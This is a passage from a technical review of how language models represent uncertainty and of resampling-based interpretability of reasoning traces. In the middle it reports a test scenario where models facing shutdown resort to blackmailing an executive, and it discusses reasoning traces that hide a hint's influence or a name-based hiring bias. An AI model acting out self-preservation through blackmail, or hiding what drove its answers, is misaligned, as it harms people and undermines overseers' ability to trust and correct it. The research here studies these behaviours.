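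The signal should also be specific to one question, not just track how difficult the conversation is overall. If a prompt contains an easy question and a hard one, a researcher should be able to read a separate degree of uncertainty for each.

*Probabilistic transfer* tests whether a model can use its uncertainty in a new task. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $k$ points, and declining to answer earns nothing. Answering pays off on average if

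$$p-k(1-p)>0,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{k}{1+k}.$$

The threshold for answering is 75% when $k=3$ and 50% when $k=1$. A researcher could teach the model the scoring rule using only questions where it is nearly certain or clearly ignorant, then test it on questions in between. If the model can use a probability it represents, it should decline a question at 70% when $k=3$ and answer it when $k=1$, without further training. There is no reason to expect a switch at those thresholds if the model has only learned to decline certain types of questions.

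Lippl and colleagues don't count picking the most probable answer as evidence, since they show that any such choice can equally well be described as maximizing some score unrelated to probability. They look instead for computations that average over a distribution, such as the expected payoff above. Computing the probability of C in the A, B, C example in a single pass also qualifies, because it requires averaging over both values of B. The small networks that Prystawski and colleagues trained in effect failed this test, because they could combine the links they had learned only by writing out the intermediate values.

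An intervention would have to pass similar tests. Suppose a probe finds a direction in the activations along which the probability of Canberra falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Pushing an activation along it should make about 60% of rollouts answer Canberra, but any push away from the word "Canberra" could do the same. The model should therefore also start declining to answer when $k=3$ while continuing to answer when $k=1$. Its confidence about other questions in the prompt shouldn't change, and the direction should work whether the doubt came from an obscure fact or an ambiguous question. None of the studies above tested all of this.

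### Carrying several possibilities without drawing a token

Some models reason in continuous thoughts, which means they feed an activation back in instead of a sampled token. They provide a direct test of whether one activation can carry several possibilities forward. The best-known method is Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"). Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a model can explore many paths at once with a single continuous thought.

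Their task is to decide which of two destinations can be reached from a starting node in a network of one-way links. Each node has its own vector of length 1, at right angles to the vectors of all the others. They construct a two-layer transformer whose $m$-th thought combines the vectors of every node within $m$ steps of the start. If those vectors are $\mathbf e_1,\dots,\mathbf e_n$, the thought is

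$$(\mathbf e_1+\dots+\mathbf e_n)/\sqrt{n}.$$

Suppose the start $r$ links to $a$ and $b$, $a$ links to $c$, and $b$ links to both $c$ and $d$. The first thought contains $r$, $a$ and $b$ in equal amounts, and the second adds $c$ and $d$. In the first layer, the marker token for each link copies the names of the two nodes it connects. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link that starts at a node it contains and adds the node that link leads to. A final operation removes faint traces of other nodes and gives the remaining nodes equal weight. After the search, the model picks whichever destination is more strongly present in the last thought.

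The number of thoughts needed is about the number of links between the two nodes farthest apart in the network. A model that writes ordinary tokens has to name one node at a time, so it must guess the right branch or backtrack. The fastest known method for such models takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes, though Zhu and colleagues haven't proved that a faster one is impossible.

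They also trained a two-layer network from scratch on problems that take three or four steps. It solved nearly all of them with continuous thoughts, but only about 75% with written steps. A twelve-layer network using written steps solved 83%, and guessing would give 50%. The training data showed only one correct path per problem, but the thoughts still resembled all the reachable nodes more than the unreachable ones, and most of all the nodes that had just become reachable.

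A thought like this holds a set of candidates, but not necessarily their probabilities. A sampler that started at $r$ and chose each link at random would be at $c$ after two steps 75% of the time and at $d$ 25% of the time. The attention step gives $c$ twice the weight of $d$, because two links lead to $c$, but the final operation makes the weights equal. Trained networks keep unequal weights, with extra weight on nodes along the correct path. Those weights could represent probabilities, which would make the thought a parametric code, but the experiments didn't test whether they do.

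Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, explain why training leads to such mixtures. Their explanation depends on $\mu$, the strength with which a thought attends to links that start at nodes it contains. A node with two incoming links gets a score of $2\mu$ and a node with one gets $\mu$, so after exponentiation the first has $e^\mu$ times the weight of the second. This factor is 2.7 at $\mu=1$, which leaves both nodes with substantial weight, but 148 at $\mu=5$, which leaves almost all the weight on one. For a simplified network, they prove that training with continuous thoughts keeps $\mu$ bounded, while earlier analyses of training without them found that similar quantities grow indefinitely.

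### What pretrained models do instead

Networks trained from scratch on one puzzle are very different from chatbots. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) looked for the same behaviour in pretrained models and mostly didn't find it.

The first method tested was *soft thinking*, which requires no training. Instead of drawing a token, the program feeds the model the average of all tokens' input vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, replacing one such soft token with the most probable token made a difference that had nearly vanished by the middle layers. The activations of the two versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

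But the soft tokens contained little uncertainty to begin with. Their average entropy was only 0.18 nats, about the same as a split of 95.5% to 4.5%, and the words in the mixture were often different punctuation marks or prepositions. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore also gave Pythia-1B equal mixtures of randomly chosen tokens. When they translated each layer's activation into token probabilities, the entropy fell sharply in the last layers. In an untrained copy of the network, it stayed high. Across checkpoints from Pythia's pretraining, the drop grew gradually.

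This suggests that pretraining teaches a model to settle on one next token. It is weaker evidence about whether the model has settled on an answer, because translating activations into token probabilities detects only alternatives that look like candidate next tokens. In the two-token example, the activation could encode X's probability of 0.62 in other directions, which this translation would miss.

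Next, they tested four pretrained models fine-tuned with Coconut. Removing the continuous thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The final answer already dominated at the first thought, so these models had learned to solve the puzzle in one pass over the question and then copy the answer forward. In models trained from scratch, the thoughts mattered and contained both the correct next node and the alternatives. Removing the thoughts lowered a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. That is well below the 50% expected from guessing between two nodes, so the removal probably also disrupted the model in other ways.

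Width mattered more than depth. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with two layers and activations of 768 values reached 96%, while one with twelve layers and 320 values reached 72%. This fits the proof by Zhu and colleagues, in which every token has its own direction, so the width of the activations must grow with the vocabulary. A real language model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than values in an activation, so its mixtures would have to overlap.

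Another test is to count the different answers a model can give after its reasoning. If a continuous chain carries several possibilities forward, sampling answers repeatedly after the same chain should reveal them. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a small GPT-2 model trained on school math got at least one answer right in 512 attempts.

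| Reasoning | GSM8K, 1 attempt | GSM8K, 512 attempts | MATH-500, 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written, new chain each time | 47.5% | 89.5% | 43.5% |
| Soft thinking, one fixed chain | 48.4% | 48.5% | 4.2% |
| CODI, one fixed chain | 37.9% | 76.3% | 30.7% |
| Kim and colleagues, new continuous chain each time | 40.5% | 78.6% | 43.4% |

After a soft-thinking chain, 511 further attempts added almost nothing, so the chain had effectively settled on one answer. CODI, which trains continuous thoughts to imitate the activations of a model that reasons in writing, left the answer much less settled. Kim and colleagues got the best results of the continuous methods on the harder problems by drawing a new chain for each answer, which puts random sampling back into the reasoning. However, the measure rewards any kind of variety, and one correct answer in 512 attempts doesn't show that answers appear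 with the right frequencies.

In Seddik and Fard's audit, CODI also did well: its continuous thoughts predicted whether a model's sampled answers would differ better than a text embedding of those answers did. The training-free methods did no better than the input embedding. So a pretrained model can learn to carry information about its uncertainty in continuous thoughts if the training encourages it. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that small models trained first on written steps and then on continuous thoughts still kept several candidates, so learning to predict written tokens doesn't by itself prevent a model from keeping them.

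Even if pretraining makes models commit to one token at a time, the experiments are weak evidence that models can explore alternatives only by sampling tokens. They show that pretrained models make little use of mixed inputs, which they never saw in training. A model could ignore those inputs and still compute a distribution over answers from ordinary text. In the two-token example, the first pass could encode the 0.62 for X even if every later pass treats $a$ as settled. But once the sampler has drawn $a$, the rest of that rollout follows $a$, so seeing what the model would write after $b$ takes another rollout.

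## What should interpretability study if uncertainty is spread over samples?

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Most of their methods examine one forward pass, or one text the model has already written. If a model's uncertainty about an answer exists only across many draws, a single text cannot show it. A single activation may show it, depending on whether the researcher reads it before or after the draw that matters.

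### Splitting the variance

In the two-token example, the model writes $a$ with probability 0.6 or $b$ with probability 0.4, and then answers X with probability 0.9 or 0.2. Let $R$ be 1 if the run ends in X and 0 otherwise, and let $W$ be the first token. The law of total variance says that

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid W)]+\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[R\mid W]).$$

The total variance is $0.62\times0.38=0.236$. The middle term is the average variance that remains after the first token, $0.6\times0.09+0.4\times0.16=0.118$. The last term is the variance from drawing the first token, $0.6\times0.28^2+0.4\times0.42^2=0.118$, so that one draw accounts for half of the total.

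An activation from the pass before the sampler picks $a$ can encode the full 0.62. After the draw, the run has a variance of only 0.09 left. A later activation could still encode the 0.62, because the prompt is part of its input, but the model needs only the 0.9 to continue correctly. The finished text, "$a$ X", shows neither probability.

The same split applies at every token of a longer trace. The probability of X starts at 0.62 and ends at 0 or 1, and the expected squares of its changes along the way add up to 0.236. For any starting probability $p$, this sum is $p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 0.25. Each change of more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so traces contain fewer than 25 such changes on average, however long they are.

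In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) split solutions to mathematics problems into steps and generated 50 rollouts from every step. In Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off, only 1.8% of steps caused a lasting change of more than 0.1 in the probability of the trace's own final answer. Fifty rollouts give each estimate a standard error of up to 0.07, so they pooled neighbouring steps to separate real changes from noise.

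### Resampling one sentence at a time

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, make the main case for studying distributions of traces. They argue that a single trace can't show what caused a reasoning model's decision. To measure a sentence's influence, they keep the text up to a chosen sentence $S_i$ and resample the rest. The importance of the sentence is a KL divergence between two answer distributions,

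$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

$A$ is the final answer when the model continues from $S_i$, and $A'$ is the final answer when it writes a new sentence $T_i$ instead. The condition $T_i\not\approx S_i$ keeps only new sentences that differ in meaning from $S_i$, as measured by a separate similarity model.

If $a$ is the sentence, the formula compares a 20% chance of X with a 90% chance, which gives a divergence of 1.36 nats. Without the condition, 60% of the replacements would be $a$ again, and the divergence would be only 0.28 nats.

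Du and colleagues object that a KL divergence has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a sentence moved the model towards its answer or away from it. The estimate is also noisy when most resampled sentences are similar to the original. If 95% of them are, a hundred rollouts leave about five usable replacements. Du and colleagues prefer the signed change in the answer's probability, but that measure is zero for an essential calculation if the model was certain to do it anyway.

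Macar and colleagues' main test used a fictional company whose AI assistant reads in the company's emails that it will be shut down that afternoon and that the executive in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. They took 20 traces from each of four models, all ending in blackmail, and generated 100 rollouts per sentence.

Models often return to an idea soon after a resample has removed it. Macar and colleagues therefore measured *resilience*, the number of times they had to resample before the idea stayed out of the trace. They also recalculated importance using only rollouts in which the idea never came back. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four resamples and had an importance of 0.001 to 0.003. A divergence of 0.003 nats is about the difference between a 50% chance and a 54% chance. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more, partly because a rollout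 that never plans blackmail will rarely end in it.

The result concerns what the model wrote, which may differ from what caused its behavior. If activations at the prompt encoded a drive for self-preservation, they could raise the rate of blackmail whether or not the model wrote a sentence about survival. Resampling the sentence wouldn't detect this effect, and Macar and colleagues don't claim to have ruled it out.

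### Inserted sentences

Earlier studies often tested reasoning by inserting sentences written by a person or another model. Macar and colleagues compared such insertions with *on-policy* sentences, which the model could plausibly have written at that point. They sampled many candidates from the model and kept those with the intended meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern. In a blackmail scenario, the insertions barely changed how often models chose blackmail, while some on-policy sentences eliminated it. The insertions had no effect on the nearby reasoning in about a quarter of cases, compared with 11% for on-policy sentences.

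A sentence the model writes for itself may contain more than doubt, such as the start of a different plan, and this could explain some of the difference. Error correction probably explains some of it too. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, invented facts and irrelevant text into the reasoning of nine models. The models usually still reached the right answer, sometimes with reasoning more than three times as long. Every model had already solved the problems used, which made recovery more likely. Still, when an inserted sentence doesn't change the answer, the model may have read it and corrected it.

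### A hint that the reasoning never mentions

Macar and colleagues also studied reasoning that leaves out something that influenced the answer. They gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. The model answered each question 100 times in both conditions, and they kept 40 questions where the hint made the hinted answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked one reasoning trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

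They then cut each trace after every sentence, attached the partial trace to the question without the hint, and generated 100 rollouts. The hinted answer became more frequent as they included more of the trace. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. So the text carried the hint's influence into runs where the prompt didn't contain the hint.

Some of this rise would appear without any hint, because Macar and colleagues chose the traces by how they ended. In the two-token example, the probability of X after the first token averages 0.62 over all runs but 0.81 over the runs that end in X. A fair comparison would use unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answer. Macar and colleagues also counted the word "Wait" across all the traces, which avoids this problem. The word appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

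Du and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen3-1.7B and got a different result. The model had to judge who was in the wrong in descriptions of everyday conflicts. At least one step clearly changed the answer's probability in 58% of responses without a hint, compared with 15% of responses with one. In their published example, the hinted answer's probability was near 1 throughout.

The studies used different models and questions, and they also measured different effects. Macar and colleagues removed the hint before resampling, which isolates the effect of the reasoning text. Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt, where it affected every rollout directly. A hint can determine the answer before the reasoning begins and still bias the reasoning enough to mislead a model that never saw the hint.

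### Many traces with one rollout per sentence

To study hiring decisions, Macar and colleagues spread their rollouts over many more traces. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. They kept each résumé the same but changed the name to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They chose eight résumés on which the model's answers varied and generated 500 traces for each résumé and name, with only one rollout from each sentence.

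One rollout shows almost nothing about a single sentence, so they sorted each résumé's sentences into 32 clusters $C$ by meaning and calculated each cluster's average effect on the probability of a yes:

$$\text{Effect}(C)=\mathbb{E}_{s_i\in C}\big[p(\text{yes}\mid s_1,\dots,s_i)-p(\text{yes}\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\big].$$

If the rollouts are independent and a cluster has 2,000 sentences, the standard error is at most about 0.016. For one sentence with 100 rollouts before it and 100 after, the standard error can be as high as 0.07.

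Sentences that called the candidate overqualified made the answer "no" more likely, and so did some that mentioned unrelated strengths, such as speaking Spanish. Clusters that appeared more often for Black women than for white men tended to make an interview more likely, consistent with a bias found in earlier work, but the correlation was only 0.25.

A separate regression attributed an average of 77.5% of the name's effect to which sentences appeared, with a significant link for five of the eight résumés. That analysis didn't use resampling, so it can't rule out that the activations determined the decision before the sentences appeared. But models almost never mention a candidate's ethnicity or gender in their reasoning, and reading any one of these traces would have shown no bias.

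### Does attention pick out the same sentences?

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared resampling with what happens inside the network. They took 20 traces from the same version of DeepSeek-R1, one right and one wrong for each of ten hard mathematics problems, and generated 100 rollouts for each sentence.

Which sentences looked important depended on the method. When the model was interrupted mid-trace and forced to answer, calculations changed the answer most. When it could keep reasoning, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had larger effects. A plan can make the later calculations nearly certain, so that they change little when they appear.

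*Attention heads* are the components that retrieve information from earlier positions. Some concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones that plan, express doubt or check a result. Sentences that received more attention from these heads tended to have larger effects on later sentences under resampling, but the correlation was only 0.22. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the predictions for later sentences changed. These changes correlated with the resampling results at 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

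These correlations are too low for attention to replace resampling. Noise in the resampled estimates lowers the correlations. Blocking attention also measures only the direct link between two sentences, while resampling includes every indirect effect. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that takes less compute and maps the direct links within one trace. The method shows how the sentences depend on one another, but not what else the model might have written.

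### Answer entropy along a trace

Another approach is to measure how uncertain the answer is at successive points in a trace. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, generated 16 rollouts at each checkpoint $k$ and computed

$$\hat H_k=-\sum_a \hat p_k(a)\ln \hat p_k(a),$$

where $\hat p_k(a)$ is the share of rollouts that end in answer $a$. In the two-token example, the true entropy is 0.66 nats at the prompt, 0.33 after $a$ and 0.50 after $b$.

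This entropy estimate is too low, as are the ten-run estimates of semantic entropy. The error is about 0.03 nats when two answers are equally likely and about 0.3 nats when ten are. The method therefore understates how much entropy falls when a trace starts with many possible answers and ends with few.

Falling entropy shows that a model is settling on an answer, which may be wrong. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues measured whether entropy and the surprise of the correct answer fell together along each trace. On school mathematics, the correlation averaged −0.32 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 for the tuned version. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of 0.80 on the same problems but −0.77 on harder ones. The researchers suggest that the harder problems exceeded the models' abilities. The limit of 600 tokens per generation may also have contributed, since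 reasoning models often write much more.

Like the output of a semantic entropy probe, this measure doesn't show which answer is ahead. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks the whole distribution over answers. Across 16 models and four tasks, traces with similar entropy could differ in which answer was ahead. The traces also varied more within each pairing of model and task than between models or between tasks. But each question had only one trace, so differences between questions can't be separated from differences between runs.

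### Text or activations?

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should study activations by default. Wang compares three hypotheses about what produces the benefits of reasoning:

- The activations do most of the work, and the text reports only part of it.
- The written text does most of the work.
- Extra computation explains the gains, whatever form it takes.

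Each hypothesis predicts which intervention should have the largest effect. Wang proposes six experimental conditions to distinguish between the hypotheses: a baseline, a targeted change to the text, a targeted change to the activations, a matched control for each change, and extra computation alone.

In Wang's experiments, the best method depended on the task. Methods that operated on activations did best on school mathematics, written plans did best on questions that required finding several documents, and extra computation did best on harder mathematics. These methods led by only two to three percentage points, and no method was consistently best on programming. Preserving the key activations while corrupting the text did 4.9 points better than the reverse on school mathematics, but 1.9 points worse on the document questions. Wang therefore draws a milder conclusion than the title suggests,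 treating activations as a working default for ordinary tasks.

A researcher who prefers activations to text still has to choose how many runs to study and which ones, because the activations after a sampled token depend on that token.

A sentence can also cause an answer without explaining it. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program calculates each number from all the earlier ones. Changing the 14 would change the 42, but the list doesn't reveal the rule. The program could even add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Someone who read 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 literally would misunderstand the numbers, although the final answer would be correct.

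Resampling would correctly show that the 14 matters in this example, but someone would still have to work out the rule. Macar and colleagues' importance measure also assumes that sentences with similar English meanings function similarly for the model, and a private code like the one above would violate that assumption.

The text of a reasoning trace is a poor guide to which steps matter. In one trace that Du and colleagues analyzed, two steps suggested looking for a mistake, but one left the probability of the final answer unchanged while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. When the researchers asked language models to find such steps by reading the trace, the best model reached about a ninth of the maximum score that measurement noise allowed. A model trained for the task reached about half of the maximum on traces with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% on traces with right answers.

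### What activations show about a given prefix

Activations reveal more about a step's role, at least under a different definition of importance. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as important if the model needs it to reach the right answer from a shortened trace. Probes identified important steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with at most 60% for a language model that read the text and 50% for guessing. The probes used only activations from the step itself, which the model computes before it writes the next step.

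But each problem had a single greedy trace, and a necessary step may appear in every run. The probes therefore don't show that activations predict which steps change the answer distribution. Testing that would require training the same kind of probe on rollout-based labels like those of Du and colleagues.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. Probes that used a single token's activation performed near chance, but probes that combined activations from the whole trace so far worked well. These could predict the answers to easier questions long before the text revealed them, while their accuracy on harder questions rose gradually as the model reasoned.

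On easy questions, probes can accurately predict the model's answer early in the trace, which implies that one answer already has most of the probability at that point. If a model answers Canberra in 70% of rollouts from a given prefix, no probe reading that prefix can correctly predict a randomly chosen rollout's answer more than 70% of the time.

Activation methods can establish how the network turns a fixed prefix into a next-token distribution. Patching, for example, might show which components raise the probability of X after $a$, but it doesn't show how often the model writes $a$.

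It can also miss an intervention's main effect. Suppose that weakening a direction in the activations lowers the probability of $a$ from 0.6 to 0.3 but leaves the probabilities of X after $a$ and after $b$ unchanged. The overall probability of X falls from 0.62 to 0.41, but a researcher who replays the old trace with $a$ already in it and checks only the final answer finds no effect.

### Combining activations with rollouts

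A better design is to probe activations before and after an uncertain token is sampled. In the two-token example, a probe for the answer's probability should output 0.62 before sampling, 0.9 after $a$ and 0.2 after $b$. As in the martingale test, the output before sampling should equal the weighted average of the later outputs. A probe that outputs 0.9 before sampling is tracking only the most likely continuation. The outputs should also match the answer's frequencies in rollouts, because a probe that always outputs 0.62 would pass the averaging test.

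The researcher should repeat the measurements over many sampled prefixes. Suppose one samples $m$ first tokens and generates $n$ answers after each. The variance of the estimated overall probability of X is

$$\frac{0.118}{m}+\frac{0.118}{mn}.$$

A hundred rollouts, each from a separately sampled first token, give an estimate of the probability from the prompt with a standard error of 0.05. The standard error rises to 0.11 with ten rollouts from each of ten first tokens, and to 0.34 with a hundred rollouts from a single first token. The last design is only about as accurate as two independent runs from the prompt, but it gives a precise estimate of the probability after that one token. The best way to divide the rollouts therefore depends on which probability is being studied.

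An intervention's effect can also vary between prefixes, so researchers should report its spread as well as its average. Instability also affects interpretability work that doesn't use sampled text. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that a component's measured causal effect varies widely from one input to another, and they recommend routinely reporting stability.

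Comparing several traces of one question also prevents a probe from relying on the question's difficulty. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) compares activations from successful and unsuccessful traces of the same question at the same relative stage.

### Costs and hidden reasoning

The traces in Bogdan and colleagues' study averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. If a typical rollout is about half as long as the full trace, 100 rollouts per sentence would require about 30 million tokens for one trace, whereas recording the activations takes a single pass over the 4,208 tokens. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues used about 1,000 GPU-hours for their entropy study, with 16 rollouts per checkpoint and models of at most 34 billion parameters. Boppana and colleagues think thorough resampling takes too much compute for models with hundreds of billions of parameters,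 and Macar and colleagues recommend it for later analysis instead of live monitoring.

Researchers could use less compute by running probes over many traces and starting most rollouts at points where the probes' predictions change sharply. Some rollouts should still start at random points to find changes that the probes miss.

Resampling also requires the exact reasoning text and a way to restart the model partway through it. The studies above used models with public weights, which make both possible. When a provider hides the reasoning, users can still repeat the prompt and count the answers. In the two-token example, they could estimate the 0.62 and the total variance of 0.236, but they couldn't tell how much of the variance came from the first token.

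Summaries of the reasoning don't solve the problem, because a run that starts from a summary has a different prefix. Even a trace that looks complete may not be the original. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a way to alter influential sentences in a visible trace to make it harder for other developers to train their own models on it. Rollouts from an altered trace would measure the model's response to inserted text, which can differ greatly from its response to text it generated itself.
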